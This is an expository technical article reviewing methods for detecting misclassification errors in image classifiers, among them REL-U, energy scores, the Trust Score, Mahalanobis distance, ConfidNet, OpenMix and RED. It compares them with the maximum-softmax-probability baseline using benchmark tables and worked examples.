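None of the scores so far depends on which classes share the probability. A photograph with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" gets the same score as one with 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "truck". But if the classifier often confuses cats with dogs and rarely confuses cats with trucks, the "cat" label may deserve less trust when the other class is "dog".

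Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, built a detector called REL-U on this idea. It gives every pair of classes a weight $d_{ij}$ and computes

$$s = \sum_i\sum_j d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

where a higher value means that the prediction is more likely to be wrong. If every pair of different classes has weight 1, the score is $1-g$, which makes DOCTOR a special case.

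REL-U learns the weights from predictions whose true labels are known. For each pair of classes, it averages the product $p_i p_j$ over the wrong predictions and over the correct ones, and compares the averages:

$$d_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\; \lambda\,\overline{p_i p_j}^{\text{ wrong}} - (1-\lambda)\,\overline{p_i p_j}^{\text{ correct}}\right), \qquad d_{ii}=0.$$

The setting $\lambda$, 0.5 by default, balances the two groups. A pair gets a large weight if its two classes often share the probability in wrong predictions but seldom do in correct ones. The weights need no iterative training because the formula is the exact solution to an optimisation problem, which is to make the average score high for wrong predictions and low for correct ones, with limits on the weights. This objective does not directly optimise the ranking, so a solution can separate the averages well and still rank predictions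 no better than MSP.

Suppose that with $\lambda = 0.5$, the average product of the cat and dog probabilities is 0.08 in wrong predictions and 0.01 in correct ones, while for cat and truck the averages are 0.002 and 0.001. The cat–dog weight is then 70 times the cat–truck weight, so the photograph with "dog" as the rival gets 70 times the score. REL-U would even rate a prediction of "cat" at 0.99 with "dog" at 0.01 as less reliable than one of "cat" at 0.90 with "truck" at 0.10. This can expose confident errors that MSP would miss if the weights are right, but it can also send very safe predictions for review if they are wrong.

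On CIFAR-10, REL-U's learned weights matched the kinds of mistakes the classifier made. Of the 244 errors in one validation set, 56 were confusions between cats and dogs, and REL-U gave that pair a high weight. With two classes, however, there is only one weight to learn, so the score is $2d_{12}\,p(1-p)$, which gives the same ranking as MSP whenever $d_{12}$ is above zero.

With more classes, the number of weights grows much faster than the number of errors available to fit them. There is one weight for each pair of classes, so ten classes need 45 weights, a hundred need 4,950 and a thousand need 499,500. Dadalto and colleagues took the labelled examples for fitting from the test set and evaluated the detector on the rest. Their CIFAR-10 network was 95.4% accurate, so a tenth of the 10,000 test images would contain about 46 errors and half would contain about 230. At 79% accuracy, half the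 CIFAR-100 test set would contain about 1,050 errors, or roughly one for every five weights. Each error affects many weights, but there is still very little evidence for estimating the weights of rarely confused classes. REL-U generally improved with more labelled data, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Where REL-U's gains came from

Dadalto and colleagues reported FPR95, the percentage of errors that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. They also included ODIN, which computes MSP after temperature scaling and a small change to the input. The results below are for networks trained with the ordinary log-loss. For the tuned detectors, they used the labelled examples to choose the temperature and the input change, as well as $\lambda$ for REL-U. The untuned detectors used $T=1$, unchanged inputs and, for REL-U, $\lambda=0.5$.

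| Network and data | MSP | ODIN, tuned | DOCTOR, tuned | REL-U, tuned | DOCTOR, untuned | REL-U, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 24.3 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

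After tuning, REL-U accepted 3.6 to 14.4 percentage points fewer errors than MSP. Without tuning, its results ranged from 2.3 points better than MSP to 0.6 points worse. The MSP results had standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.8 points across ten random splits. Untuned REL-U was slightly worse than untuned DOCTOR in every row, even though it still had its learned weights. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from tuning, and the ODIN results show that MSP benefits from tuning too.

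REL-U did best in 11 of the 20 combinations of network, data set and training method. It did worse than MSP in three of the four cases where the network was trained with logit normalisation, which controls the size of the logits. Dadalto and colleagues note that the methods had similar AUROC values, so the gains were concentrated around the chosen threshold and did not extend to the whole ranking.

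Their ImageNet test shows that learned weights may be useful when a network is badly calibrated. The network's confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 41 percentage points, and DOCTOR accepted 76.0% of errors while REL-U accepted 51.7%. After temperature scaling, which fits a single number, the figures were 55.4% and 53.0%, so DOCTOR got almost the same benefit from scaling as REL-U had from its learned weights.

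### Why large logits mislead

The maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, and the energy score use the logits directly. Energy, with the sign chosen so that higher values mean more confidence, is

$$E = \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Both have a simple relation to the baseline:

$$\ln \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - E.$$

The logarithm of the MSP is thus the maximum logit minus the energy, and the overall level of the logits cancels out in the subtraction. Either score alone still depends on that level. Adding 5 to every logit raises both scores by 5 but leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the log-loss, unchanged, so training does not directly tie the overall level to whether a prediction is correct. The proof for two classes doesn't apply to these scores, because two inputs with the same probabilities can have logits at different levels and therefore different scores.

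Energy has a further problem, which a close rival brings out:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 5, 4.9, 0 | 0.52 | 5 | 5.65 |

The prediction in the bottom row is little better than a coin toss between two classes. The maximum logit is the same in both rows, but the energy is higher in the bottom row because the rival's logit adds to the sum. A higher rival logit therefore raises the energy-based confidence score even though it makes the prediction more doubtful.

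This behaviour makes more sense for detecting unknown inputs, the task energy was designed for. A photograph with few of the features the network has learned may get low logits for every class. A photograph that strongly resembles both a cat and a dog may get two high logits, which are good evidence that the input is familiar but not that the predicted label is right.

Energy also did worse than MSP in earlier tests by Granese and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.787 on CIFAR-100 compared with 0.869 for MSP. Kalita and Singh attribute energy's poor results in their own tests to the last layers of their networks, which they had trained for only five epochs on top of fixed features and which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shin and Kim found large deficits for energy in standard, fully trained ImageNet networks.

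### How the scores did in the 2026 tests

Kalita and Singh mainly studied whether predictions stay the same when the image changes slightly, but they also compared the output scores on undistorted images. The table gives average AUROC for their 16 convolutional networks. STL-10 consists of everyday photographs, Intel-Scene of landscapes and buildings, and OCTMNIST of retinal scans.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST | All |
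|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Negative entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Maximum logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

Entropy beat MSP only on OCTMNIST, by 0.004. The margin did slightly better than MSP on other networks, with 0.895 against 0.891 on vision transformers and 0.921 against 0.920 on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each run used only 1,000 test images, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between margin and MSP, so these results are best treated as ties. When the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on distorted versions of its test images, the AUROC over all distortions together was 0.837 for entropy, 0.836 for DOCTOR and 0.835 for MSP.

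Shin and Kim included the output scores among the competitors to their own feature-based detector. They tested ImageNet networks on 77 shifted test sets, made up of 75 sets of artificially distorted photographs, one of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A) and one of drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R). These are the average AUROC values for three of the networks:

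| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |

The order is the same for all three networks, but the loss from using raw logits varies widely. Energy lost 0.157 on EfficientNet-B4, about half as much on ViT-B/16, and only 0.03 to 0.05 in each of the four groups of distortions on a ResNet-50. A user therefore can't assume that energy will do nearly as well as MSP on one network because it did on another.

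DOCTOR stayed much closer to the baseline. Across 385 combinations of network and test set, covering five networks, it matched or beat MSP in 64 by e-AURC and in 59 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.032. It compared best with MSP on ResNet-50, where it was slightly ahead on average for three of the four groups of distortions, and also ahead on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The largest of these gains was on ImageNet-A, where DOCTOR had an AUROC of 0.558 and MSP 0.554, both only a little better than chance.

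## How do detectors use internal features or learn from past mistakes?

Without extra tuning, the output scores gained little over MSP. Other detectors use the classifier's internal features, or train a second network on examples the classifier got right and wrong. The best-known designs date from 2018 and 2019 and leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

### Distances to labelled examples

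Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the Trust Score, which compares a prediction with the labelled examples closest to the input. For each class, the method uses each example's ten nearest neighbours in that class to find the most isolated examples, and discards a chosen share of them as possible outliers. For a new input, it then finds the distance $d_{\text{pred}}$ to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and the distance $d_{\text{other}}$ to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is

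$$\text{Trust Score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}.$$

Suppose a photograph has two features, both equal to 0. The nearest cat in the labelled data has features (3, 4), the nearest dog (0, 2) and the nearest fox (6, 8), so the distances are 5, 2 and 10. If the classifier predicts "cat", the Trust Score is 2/5 = 0.4, which warns that the photograph is closer to another class. If it predicts "dog", the nearest other class is "cat" and the score is 5/2 = 2.5.

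To compute the score, the method needs examples with true labels, such as the training set, but not labelled errors. However, Jiang and colleagues did use errors to choose what share of examples to discard. The method can be applied to any classifier, and it can measure distances between raw inputs or between a network's internal activations.

Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score in 2018 on five small benchmark data sets, using a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. The predictions with the lowest Trust Scores consistently included more errors than the same number of predictions with the lowest classifier confidence. But the Trust Score brought little or no improvement for convolutional networks on the image data sets MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and Jiang and colleagues called the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result".

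They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough one means it disagrees. The proof does not cover errors that even the best possible classifier would make.

### Why distances lose meaning

The usual explanation for the poor results on images is that distances become less informative as the number of features grows. If features were independent random numbers from one normal distribution, the squared distances between pairs of inputs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/D}$ times their mean, where $D$ is the number of features. That is 100% of the mean for two features but only 6% for 512. With 512 features, the nearest example of every class would be about equally far away, so the Trust Score would be close to 1 for almost any prediction. Real features cluster by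 class, so the distances between inputs vary more than in this example.

High dimensions also increase the amount of data needed. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the error in locating each class includes a term that shrinks as $n^{-1/(2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Halving this term takes 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 20. If the data lie near a surface of fewer dimensions, that surface's dimension replaces $D$, so the requirement may be much lower in practice.

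Dimension is probably only part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues saw little difference between using the logits, a hidden layer, or that layer reduced to 20 dimensions, even though a CIFAR-10 network has only ten logits. In a test on handwritten digits, the Trust Score's advantage shrank as they trained the network longer and it became more accurate. Training moves inputs of the same class together and different classes apart, so distances in the last layers of a good network may mostly repeat the information in MSP.

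### Distance to a class average

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarised each class by a Gaussian distribution instead of storing its examples. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of the penultimate features for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features spread around these means and is the same for all classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input with features $f$ to a class is

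$$D_c^2 = (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c),$$

and the confidence score is $-\min_c D_c^2$, so inputs close to some class mean get high confidence.

The inverse covariance scales each difference by the usual spread in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, a difference of 2 from the class mean gives a squared distance of 1 in the first feature and 4 in the second.

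Fitting the Gaussians requires only training images and their class labels, not labelled errors. The full method also changes each input slightly to raise its score, and adds up distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues chose how much weight to give each layer by training a small detector on validation samples, but they report that the method keeps its performance when tuned with training samples alone.

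Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis score with MSP on unfamiliar inputs. Using a network trained on CIFAR-10, they tested how well each method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN. MSP had an AUROC of 0.899, the basic Mahalanobis score 0.939 and the full method 0.991. They also tested adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to fool the network, but these results don't show how well the score finds ordinary mistakes.

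There is a reason to expect worse results on ordinary mistakes. If the features of every class really followed Gaussians with the same covariance, and all classes were equally common, the probability of each class would be proportional to $e^{-D_c^2/2}$. Consider two inputs to a cat–dog classifier:

| $D^2$ to "cat" | $D^2$ to "dog" | Mahalanobis score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.52 |
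| 9 | 25 | −9 | 0.9997 |

The Mahalanobis score ranks the top prediction as more reliable, although the same Gaussian model gives it an almost 50% chance of being wrong. The bottom input is unusual for a cat but far more unusual for a dog. The score depends only on the distance to the nearest class, while the chance of error depends on how much farther away the other class is.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) makes the same point more generally by comparing the best rejection rules for the two tasks. Chow's rule is best for detecting errors on known classes, while the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs rejects those that are rare among known inputs relative to unknown ones. With two Gaussian classes, errors are concentrated between the classes, but unfamiliar inputs may also lie far out on either side, where MSP is high. This may explain why Shin and Kim found that feature-based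 detectors of unknown inputs were worse than MSP at detecting errors on known classes.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. They chose this target because it is low for errors even when the classifier was confident. For the photograph with outputs of 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "fox", the MSP is 0.67 whatever the photograph shows. The true-class probability is also 0.67 if it shows a cat, but 0.24 if it shows a dog and 0.09 if it shows a fox.

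If the true class has a probability above ½, no other class can have more, so the prediction must be correct. If the true class has a probability below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the prediction must be wrong. The true-class probabilities of correct and wrong predictions can overlap only between these limits, and Corbière and colleagues saw very little overlap on CIFAR-10.

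A detector in use doesn't have the true class, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the input. Corbière and colleagues built and trained it as follows:

1. They trained the classifier in the usual way and froze it.
2. They attached five new layers to its penultimate features, ending in one output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1.
3. They trained these layers on the classifier's own labelled training data with the squared loss
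$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat c(x_i)-p_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$
where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class $y_i$.
4. They copied the layers that compute the features and adjusted the copy to improve the estimate, while the original classifier stayed as it was.

Adjusting the copied layers raised AP-Error from 0.439 to 0.459 for a small network on MNIST and from 0.727 to 0.737 on CIFAR-100. Making ConfidNet deeper did not improve results further, according to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020).

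The near-perfect separation by the true-class probability does not carry over to ConfidNet's estimates. The best a network can do under a squared loss is to predict the average target for inputs like the one it receives. With true probabilities $q_k$, that average is

$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k.$$

If the classifier's outputs are correct, $q_k$ equals $p_k$ and the sum is DOCTOR's score $g$. In that case, $g$ cannot rank predictions better than MSP, so ConfidNet can improve on MSP only if it uses the features to learn where the outputs are wrong.

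A simpler target would be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With unlimited data, a network trained on this target would learn the exact chance that each prediction is right, which is what Chow's rule requires. The argument for the true-class probability is that it gives more information per example when errors are few. For example, it gives different targets to errors where the true class got 0.45 and 0.01, and to correct predictions where it got 0.55 and 0.99. When Corbière and colleagues used the right-or-wrong target with a log-loss instead of the true-class probability, AP-Error fell from 0.499 to 0.480 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.505 to 0.490 on CamVid, a road-scene dataset in which the network classifies every pixel.

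### What ConfidNet gained in 2019

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with MSP and the Trust Score on the same classifiers:

| Data and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Trust Score | AUROC, ConfidNet | AP-Error, MSP | AP-Error, Trust Score | AP-Error, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
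| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.934 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.921 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

ConfidNet had the best result in every row, but its AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.007 above that of MSP. The Trust Score clearly beat MSP only on the fully connected MNIST network. Its CamVid result is hard to interpret because finding nearest neighbours among so many pixels required too much computation, so the researchers used a small sample of them.

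The large AP-Error gains on MNIST were measured on few errors. At the threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, MSP accepted 5.56% of the convolutional network's errors and ConfidNet accepted 3.33%. These percentages would fit 5 and 3 errors out of 90, and 90 errors would mean an accuracy of 99.1%. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.009 for an AUROC of 0.986 from 90 errors, more than four times the AUROC gain of 0.002.

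The CIFAR results are more reliable. In a later set of results with the same kind of network, ConfidNet averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on CIFAR-10, against 0.912 for MSP, and 0.872 on CIFAR-100, against 0.859. The standard deviations were about 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 or less on CIFAR-100, so the gain looks real, but it is small for a method that needs a second network.

### When the classifier leaves few errors to learn from

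ConfidNet learns low confidence mainly from the classifier's mistakes on its training data. A classifier that has nearly memorised these data makes few mistakes on them and gives the true class a probability close to 1 on almost every example. ConfidNet is trained to predict this probability, so its target hardly varies. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that ConfidNet may then fail.

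Labelled data that the classifier has not seen would contain a larger share of errors, and these would be more like the errors it makes in use. Corbière and colleagues tried this by training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data. On the fully connected MNIST network, AP-Error fell from 0.57 to 0.33, below MSP's 0.38. It also fell below MSP's score on the convolutional MNIST network and on SVHN. A tenth of the MNIST training set is 6,000 images, which would contain only about 60 errors at 99% accuracy.

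CIFAR-100 was the only case where held-out data helped, and the gain in AP-Error was just 0.002. The classifier was 95.6% accurate on the training data and 66.0% accurate on the held-out data. If the researchers split the 50,000 images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 held out, the classifier made about 2,000 errors on the training data and 1,700 on the held-out data. Holding out more data would provide more errors but leave less data for training the classifier.

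ConfidNet has few errors to learn from and has to relearn much of what MSP already provides. RED, a later method, keeps MSP and uses a Gaussian process to learn only a correction to it.

### Learning correctness from the logits

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) trained a small network on the logits alone. They had noticed that correctly classified MNIST images had higher logits on average than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, a difference in overall level that softmax removes. Their detector, Introspection-Net, has three layers of 128 units and learns to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, again with a squared loss.

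The detector needs labelled errors to learn from, but the MNIST classifier was 99.65% accurate and got only 35 of the 10,000 test images wrong, which was too few. Aigrain and Detyniecki therefore pasted black squares onto test images and kept the ones the classifier then got wrong. They trained the detector on 5,000 ordinary images and 700 examples of each of eight kinds of failure: these artificial errors, three kinds of adversarial image, two kinds of random noise, and images from two other data sets.

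The 2019 results depended heavily on the kind of failure. These are the AUROC values for some of them:

| Classifier and failure | MSP | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, errors | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, errors | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM attack | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool attack | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

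BIM and DeepFool are methods for producing adversarial images. The detector made its large gains on noise and BIM after training on those same kinds of failure, so the gains don't show how it would handle a new kind. Aigrain and Detyniecki name the need for such training examples as one of the detector's main drawbacks.

The Introspection-Net paper describes the three methods as "fairly similar" at detecting errors. Introspection-Net's AUROC was higher than MSP's by 0.015 on MNIST and 0.022 on CIFAR-10. With about 2,000 errors and 2,000 correct predictions, sampling error alone would not easily explain these differences. But the detector was trained on errors made in the same artificial way as the test errors, and natural errors may have a different pattern of logits.

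### Training the classifier so that MSP ranks better

Another approach is to retrain the classifier and keep MSP as the detector, but some popular training methods make MSP worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true class, often improves calibration. However, Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.908 to 0.819 on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. According to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, such methods lower confidence on all examples and erase information about which ones are hard, so more correct and wrong predictions end up with the same score.

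*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used images from outside the known classes to teach the network about uncertainty. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for such images. This helps it recognise unfamiliar inputs but also lowers its confidence in correct predictions. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure raised the share of errors accepted from 30% to 39%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

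OpenMix adds an extra class for outside images and blends each one with a training image. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% outside image gets the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "extra class". The network learns from both ordinary and blended images. At test time, the detector computes MSP over the original classes only. The method needs a large collection of outside images (300,000 in the CIFAR tests) but no labelled errors.

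The method works best with both the extra class and blending. On a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the extra class without blending raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.912. Blending without the extra class, with the outside part of the label spread over the known classes, lowered it to 0.871. The complete method reached 0.921. On strongly distorted CIFAR-10 images, the complete method raised the average AUROC from 0.733 to 0.804.

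The flat-minima approach needs no additional images. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if such changes rarely turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, the correct class must score well above the others. They therefore expected flat minima to widen the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions. This reasoning supports higher confidence in correct predictions better than it supports lower confidence in wrong ones, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

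Their method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation first finds the small change in the weights $\theta$ that raises the loss most, approximately

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},$$

where $\rho$ sets its size. It then updates the weights with the gradient at $\theta+\epsilon$ instead of at $\theta$, so each step needs two gradient computations. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the weights from many points late in training. That stage can otherwise harm the detector: *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* shows a network whose AUROC fell near the end of training while its accuracy was still rising.

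### Why these gains are harder to compare

Both methods produce a new classifier with different errors. The table gives accuracy and the AUROC of MSP after each kind of training, as reported in 2023 and 2024:

| Network and data | Ordinary training | OpenMix | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3%, 0.901 | 95.0%, 0.921 | 94.4%, 0.941 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.9%, 0.931 | 97.2%, 0.948 | 96.6%, 0.957 |
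| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 73.3%, 0.849 | 75.8%, 0.858 | 75.6%, 0.874 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.8%, 0.885 | 82.6%, 0.891 | 82.2%, 0.899 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together in every row, and a user who can retrain the classifier benefits from both. The top row has the strongest evidence of better ranking, since flat-minima training raised AUROC by 0.039 and barely changed accuracy. Even there, the new classifier's mistakes may have been easier to detect.

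On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet misclassified about 409 of 10,000 test images after ordinary training and 284 after OpenMix. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the number of accepted errors fell from about 123 to 63. If the share of errors accepted had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced that number to about 86. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for more of the improvement than better detection does.

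The difference in accuracy matters even more in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of OpenMix with ConfidNet. They took the ConfidNet results from an earlier paper that also used VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix had an AURC of 0.073 and ConfidNet 0.108. Subtracting the reported e-AURC from each gives the best AURC possible for that classifier, 0.037 for OpenMix and 0.061 for ConfidNet. These correspond to error rates of about 26% and 33%. About 0.024 of the 0.035 difference in AURC would therefore remain even if both detectors ranked their predictions perfectly. AUROC was almost equal, at 0.875 for OpenMix and 0.872 for ConfidNet.

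## How does RED correct the confidence score, and when did it beat the baseline?

RED (Residual-based Error Detection) keeps the MSP and learns only a residual, the amount to add to or subtract from it. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so RED and MSP can be compared on exactly the same errors. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, adapted RED from RIO, their earlier method for correcting the predictions of models that output a number instead of a class.

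### Turning mistakes into residuals

RED needs a trained classifier and labelled examples. It gives each example a target $c_i$, which is 1 if the classifier got it right and 0 if it got it wrong. The residual is the target minus the MSP:

$$r_i = c_i - \text{MSP}_i.$$

A wrong prediction with an MSP of 0.92 has a residual of −0.92, and a correct one with the same MSP has a residual of +0.08. RED trains a second model to predict these residuals, then uses $\text{MSP} + \hat r$ as the confidence score for a new prediction, where $\hat r$ is its predicted residual.

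Suppose the classifier makes 100 predictions at an MSP of 0.92 and gets 92 of them right. The residuals add up to 92 × 0.08 − 8 × 0.92 = 0, so on average these predictions need no correction. But if all eight errors are dark photographs, the residuals are negative on average for dark photographs and positive for the others. A model that can distinguish dark photographs from bright ones will lower the scores of the dark ones and raise the scores of the bright ones. Grouping loss arises in this situation, where predictions share one MSP but have different chances of being wrong.

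With unlimited data, RED's score would become the true chance that the classifier is right, as would the output of a network trained directly on the targets 1 and 0. Real data sets contain few classifier errors, so performance depends heavily on how the second model generalises from them.

### What a Gaussian process does

RED's second model is a Gaussian process, a method for predicting a number at a new point from the numbers at known points. Before it uses any data, a Gaussian process assumes that the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, here with mean zero. Points that are close together have strongly correlated values, and points far apart have almost independent ones. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between two points. RED uses the common radial basis function,

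$$k(a,b) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ sets how large the values tend to be and $\ell$, the length scale, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

With a single known residual $r_1$ at the point $x_1$, the prediction at a new point $x_*$ is

$$\hat r = \frac{k(x_*,x_1)}{s^2+\sigma_n^2}\;r_1.$$

The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ allows for chance, since the classifier may be right about one of two nearly identical inputs and wrong about the other. With $s^2 = 1$, $\sigma_n^2 = 0.25$ and one known residual of −0.92, the predicted residual is −0.74 at the same point, −0.37 where the kernel has fallen to half its maximum, and zero far away. A new prediction with an MSP of 0.92 would score 0.18, 0.55 or 0.92 in these three places.

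With many known residuals, collected in a vector $\mathbf r$, the prediction is

$$\hat r = \mathbf k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf r,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between all pairs of training points and $\mathbf k_*$ those between the new point and each training point. The inverse prevents double counting, so ten errors at almost the same place count for less than ten times one error. The Gaussian process also gives the variance of the residual:

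$$\operatorname{var}(r_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

The variance is small near training points and rises towards its starting value far from them. It depends only on where the training points lie, not on the residuals.

### Similar inputs and similar outputs

RED measures similarity in two ways and adds the results. One kernel compares the inputs, and the other compares the full vectors of softmax probabilities:

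$$k = k_{\text{in}}(x_i,x_j) + k_{\text{out}}(p_i,p_j).$$

The following example uses both kernels. Prediction A is wrong and prediction B is correct. They have the same softmax outputs, with an MSP of 0.92, but very different inputs. Each kernel has a maximum of 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. Between A and B, the output kernel is 0.5 and the input kernel is 0. The new predictions below all have an MSP of 0.92. If a new input is close to that of A or B, its input-kernel value with that prediction's input is 0.45.

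| New prediction | Predicted residual | RED score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, input close to A | −0.65 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Same outputs, input close to B | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Same outputs, input unlike both | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Outputs and input unlike both | 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

MSP ranks all four equally, while RED ranks the one close to A, the known mistake, far below the others. The score for the one close to B also falls slightly, although B was correct, because the output kernel spreads A's residual to every prediction with the same outputs.

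Qiu and Miikkulainen fitted the noise variance, the size of each kernel and its length scales by maximising the log marginal likelihood of the residuals,

$$\log p(\mathbf r) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf r^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf r - \tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert - \tfrac N2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term favours settings that make the observed residuals likely, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost any residuals. Each input feature has its own length scale, so training can reduce a feature's influence to almost nothing by making its length scale very long. This means fitting many length scales, which is hard on small data sets. One of the test sets, a collection of heart recordings, has 262 features and only about 360 training examples.

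An exact Gaussian process also needs a matrix with one row and one column per training example. For the largest data set tested, with about 104,000 training examples, the matrix would have nearly 11 billion entries. RED therefore uses an approximation that summarises the training data by 50 representative points. This makes the computation manageable, but 50 points can't represent hundreds of isolated errors separately.

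### Why the score falls back to MSP, and what that protects

A Gaussian process with mean zero predicts zero wherever it has no relevant data, so a RED score far from the training data is just the MSP. An ordinary neural network may output any value for an unfamiliar input. Qiu and Miikkulainen cite the Gaussian process's return to zero to explain why RED was almost never worse than MSP in their tests, and conclude that there is "almost no risk" in adding it to a classifier.

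RED adds its input kernel and output kernel together, so it leaves the MSP uncorrected only if both the input and the classifier's outputs are unlike those in the training data. An input unlike the training data may still produce outputs similar to those seen in training, such as 0.99 for one class. The output kernel then applies the usual correction for predictions with those outputs, as in the third row of the example.

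The ranking can still suffer when RED leaves the MSP unchanged. If a classifier is overconfident and RED lowers most familiar predictions from 0.92 to about 0.80, an unfamiliar prediction that stays at 0.92 will rank above them. The fallback prevents arbitrary corrections, but it can't make the MSP reliable for inputs on which the classifier is unreliable.

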